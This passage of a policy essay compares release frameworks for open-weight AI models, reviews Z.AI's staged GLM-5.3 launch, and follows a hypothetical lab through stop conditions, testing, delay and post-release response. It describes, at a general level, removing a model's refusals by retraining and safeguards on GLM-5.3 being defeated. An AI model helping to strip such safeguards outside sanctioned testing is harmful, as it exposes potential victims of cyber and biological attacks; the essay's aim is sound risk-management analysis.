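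The other four are the Centre for Future Generations' proposal, dated July 2025, Thinking Machines' staged path from July 2026, Meta's framework, and the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026. They compare as follows:

| Test | Srikumar and colleagues | NIST | *Beyond the Binary* | Thinking Machines | Meta | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that stops or delays release | No | Left to developers | Left to future standards | Not yet | Yes, with figures | Yes, in a companion document |
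| Assumes safeguards will be removed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, for open releases | Yes |
| Names its baseline | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside testers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Where Meta considers it appropriate | Yes, for the most capable models |
| Tasks along the chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Plan for harm found after release | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
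| Admits what is unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six documents admit uncertainty, which places no burden on a developer. They are weakest on stopping a release and on responding after one, where a commitment could be burdensome. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet set out the risk thresholds that would count against an open release. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, proposed five changes to NIST's draft and listed risk thresholds first. Thinking Machines acknowledged the same gap in July, saying that it had not worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should pause the process, and that it planned to publish stop conditions later.

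Meta's framework has the clearest figures, but the 2026 version is less clear about what follows from them. In the 2025 version, Meta's instruction was "Do not release" for a high-risk model and "Stop" for a critical one. The 2026 version allows Meta to proceed in both cases if it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also made the definition of high risk stricter, so that a model now only has to contribute substantially to a catastrophe rather than "uniquely enable" it.

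Proceeding with safeguards is reasonable for a hosted model. For open weights, Meta says it will test the safeguards against people who can retrain the model. Since modest retraining defeats nearly all safeguards, applying the rule faithfully would usually mean keeping a high-risk model's weights private. But one of Meta's examples of an acceptable result in biology is a model that responds safely to at least 80% of dangerous requests, and to 40% under typical attacks. That result would offer almost no protection once the weights were public. Meta doesn't make clear in its framework whether it would apply this example to an open release.

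Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes the decision. *Beyond the Binary* criticizes Meta for publishing Llama 4 without showing how it had performed against the previous framework. Meta now promises a report on every frontier release and an update whenever it opens a previously closed model. That promise will soon apply if Meta publishes the weights of its next Muse Spark model as planned.

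### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues wrote the only one of these documents that is devoted to the most capable open-weight models and covers their whole life, from training data to misuse after release. They adapted it from a general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. Many of that framework's precautions depended on the developer controlling access, so Tse and colleagues looked for where publishing the weights would make them fail.

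They judge a release on four dimensions:

- *Deployment environment* is where and how people will use the model. A hosted model runs under one company's rules. A published one may end up in a hospital, a bank or a bedroom, in countries with very different laws.
- *Threat source* is who or what might cause the harm. The human attackers range from ordinary users with ready-made tools, through skilled developers and professional teams, to groups with resources comparable to the developer's own.
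- *Enabling capability* is what the model makes possible without safeguards. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model through further training.
- *Societal resilience* is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm. It improves when clinics patch their software or when companies that sell DNA check their orders.

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that amount, so the same model might be too dangerous this year and acceptable next year.

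The thresholds for open weights are lower because a model can do more harm after publication than its behaviour beforehand suggests. Novices entered 12 out of 100 of Larkfield's practice networks with the model's refusals in place and 36 without them. If society could tolerate 20, Larkfield could offer the model through its API, where the refusals and filters mostly hold, but publishing it would take the number well above 20. For the number to stay within that limit after publication, it would have to be well below 12 beforehand.

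A laboratory can easily count this danger twice. If Larkfield has already measured the stripped model at 36, it should not also lower the limit from 20 to 10 to account for stripping. It should still leave some room below the limit in case attackers' tools improve. Meta applies the same standards to open and closed releases but tests a model more aggressively before releasing it openly, which has a similar result.

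The model falls into one of three zones, depending on how it is judged on the four dimensions. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even for versions deliberately made harmful, and the developer may publish the weights with documentation and a way to receive reports. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it reassesses the model.

The yellow zone differs most from the rules for closed models. Those rules rely on the host's controls over its users, which end once the weights are published. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend alternatives such as staged release, access for vetted researchers, downloads for approved users, or an API while the developer decides whether to release the weights. Downloads for approved users are the riskiest of these because one careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights public.

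They also want developers to test again after any material change to the training, the tools the model can use or the form of release. Testing should be most intensive for models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter for those well below them. A laboratory like Larkfield could test too little if it relied on that scale, because a model can trail the closed frontier by months and still be the best one that anybody can download and strip of its safeguards. Its developer should therefore also compare it with other open models when deciding how much to test.

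The framework has two larger gaps. Tse and colleagues offer only an overall judgement as a way to combine the four dimensions, so two honest laboratories could put the same model in different zones. They also refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society at once. If the limit were based on clinics in the least prepared country, hardly any capable model could pass, but if it were based on rich countries, the poorest clinics would bear most of the risk. Larkfield could reduce this problem by naming the groups it expects attackers to target and recording how well prepared each one is.

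### What Z.AI did with GLM-5.3

Z.AI had faced this kind of decision three months before the framework came out. On 14 August 2026 it launched GLM-5.3 and announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. Z.AI also opened a site for disclosing flaws its models had found, more than 2,400 by its count, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication.

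The GLM-5.3 release shows why developers should test a model again after further training. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training. Z.AI had deliberately trained it to find software flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected. On a test of attacks against hardened software, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. A laboratory that had reused GLM-5.2's safety assessment because the base was the same would have missed this increase.

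Z.AI took several steps that its framework later recommended for the yellow zone. It widened access in stages, involved outsiders, compared the model with rival models and gave some defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary precaution with OpenAI and Anthropic's policy of requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks.

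The case for a longer delay depends on how dangerous GLM-5.3 was. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may have been excessive, because British and American government testers had found that Kimi K3, another open model, could not take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in about 20 of them. But Kimi K3 scored only 32.2 on the test where GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, so its failures are weak evidence about the newer model.

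Two weeks was probably too short for the defenders. Some of the flaws on Z.AI's site were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. A maintainer has to confirm such a flaw, write a patch and distribute it, and then thousands of organisations have to install it. The extra work on safeguards did not achieve much either, since the simple techniques that Fasano and colleagues later tried defeated the safeguards most of the time.

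There is also little public information about the tests. The model card lists many scores, including several for hacking, but it reports no safety tests, does not describe how Z.AI strengthened the safeguards, and gives deployers no advice about misuse. Outsiders cannot learn from it which result would have kept the weights private. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, write that the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They cite Z.AI's statement on launch day, two weeks before the weights were due, so it can only have described a plan. Z.AI may well have followed the plan, but outsiders cannot verify this.

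Even with these faults, the release was more careful than publishing on the first day. A better version would have set a stop condition at the start, made the delay depend on progress with the patches, and included a page of test results at the end. These changes would have needed few extra resources.

### Larkfield's decision from start to finish

Larkfield begins by writing down its stop conditions before anyone has seen a result. All the figures are invented.

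1. It will keep the weights private if the stripped model gives novices clearly more help with a known biological threat than existing open models do.
2. It will also keep them private if novices using the stripped model enter more than 54 of 100 practice networks, which is 50 more than they enter without AI.
3. It will delay publication if the model enters at least 3 more networks than the best existing open model, or finds a new flaw in widely used software.

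The numbers are judgement calls, and another laboratory might choose different ones. It matters more that Larkfield cannot quietly change them after seeing the results.

Its staff then remove the refusals from a copy of each model, train the copies to be better at dangerous tasks and run the tests. The laptop version enters 9 networks, about as many as similar small models, and finds no new flaws. It is also no better at biology than those models. None of the stop conditions applies, so Larkfield can publish it next month as planned.

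The main model breaks into 36 networks and finds the flaw in the clinics' record-keeping software. Larkfield gives the weights to an independent security company, which uses better tools and gets the model into 41 networks. The same tools raise the best existing open model from 31 to 35, so the release would add six break-ins per hundred attempts instead of five, and the total is higher than Larkfield had thought. A government institute tests the model's biology and finds nothing beyond what people can already download. These results require Larkfield to delay the release, but not to keep the weights private.

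Larkfield postpones the main release by two months. It reports the flaw to the software's maker, who needs three weeks to produce a patch, and gives hospital security teams early access for the full two months. It also studies its API logs and finds that several banned accounts were trying to attack the same school payroll system, so it warns that system's maker too. After the two months, a panel that includes one outsider checks whether the patch is available and whether anyone has found a new reason to wait. The panel can extend the delay by a month, but it must publish its reason. It finds no reason to extend the delay, so Larkfield goes ahead with the release.

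The fixed limit of 54 will matter more to later releases. If each new laboratory adds five break-ins to Larkfield's 41, the third will reach 56 and have to keep its weights private under the same rule, unless the clinics' defences have improved by then.

Most models do not need all of this. In the table below, a riskier model is one that meets a condition for delay or matches the best open models in a dangerous ability. Larkfield's main model is riskier in this sense, but its laptop version needs only the minimum.

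| Stage | Minimum for any capable general model | Only for a riskier model |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Written stop conditions and named baselines | An outsider reviews the conditions |
| Testing | Cheap tests on a copy without refusals, and more if the results are worrying | Training that strengthens dangerous abilities, and full access for outside testers |
| Access before publication | Nothing extra if the tests find nothing new | Monitored API, early access for likely victims, time for patches |
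| Decision | A named person records the reasons | A panel with an outside member can postpone the release |
| Publication | Model card, tests for deployers, address for reports | Help for hosting platforms in recognising altered copies |
| After release | Someone reads the reports and can issue warnings | Contacts agreed in advance with platforms, software makers and officials |

If the government institute had found that the main model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, the two extra months would not have helped, because software patches can't protect people from a virus. Larkfield would have kept the weights private, offered the model through its API with strict filters on biology, let vetted researchers study it, and started training a successor on filtered data.

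Suppose instead that a researcher writes to Larkfield's reporting address ten weeks after publication. She has retrained the model over a weekend and taught it to break into an ordering system that 600 pharmacies use. Larkfield's tests had missed this. The same day, Larkfield tells the system's maker how the attack works and warns the pharmacies without describing the method. It alerts the government's cyber agency and asks hosting platforms to look for copies retrained the same way. When the patch is ready, Larkfield adds the finding to the model card.

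Larkfield leaves the weights online because thousands of people already have them, and attackers would infer from a sudden withdrawal that there was something to look for. It would take the weights down if the model were newly found to be able to help make a pathogen. That would not recover the existing copies, but it would make the weights harder for some would-be attackers to get, and there would be no patch to wait for.

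Larkfield also has to add the researcher's method to its own tests. When it runs the method on the model it had hoped to publish in the autumn, the model breaks into the pharmacy system's main competitor, so the release has to wait for another patch.
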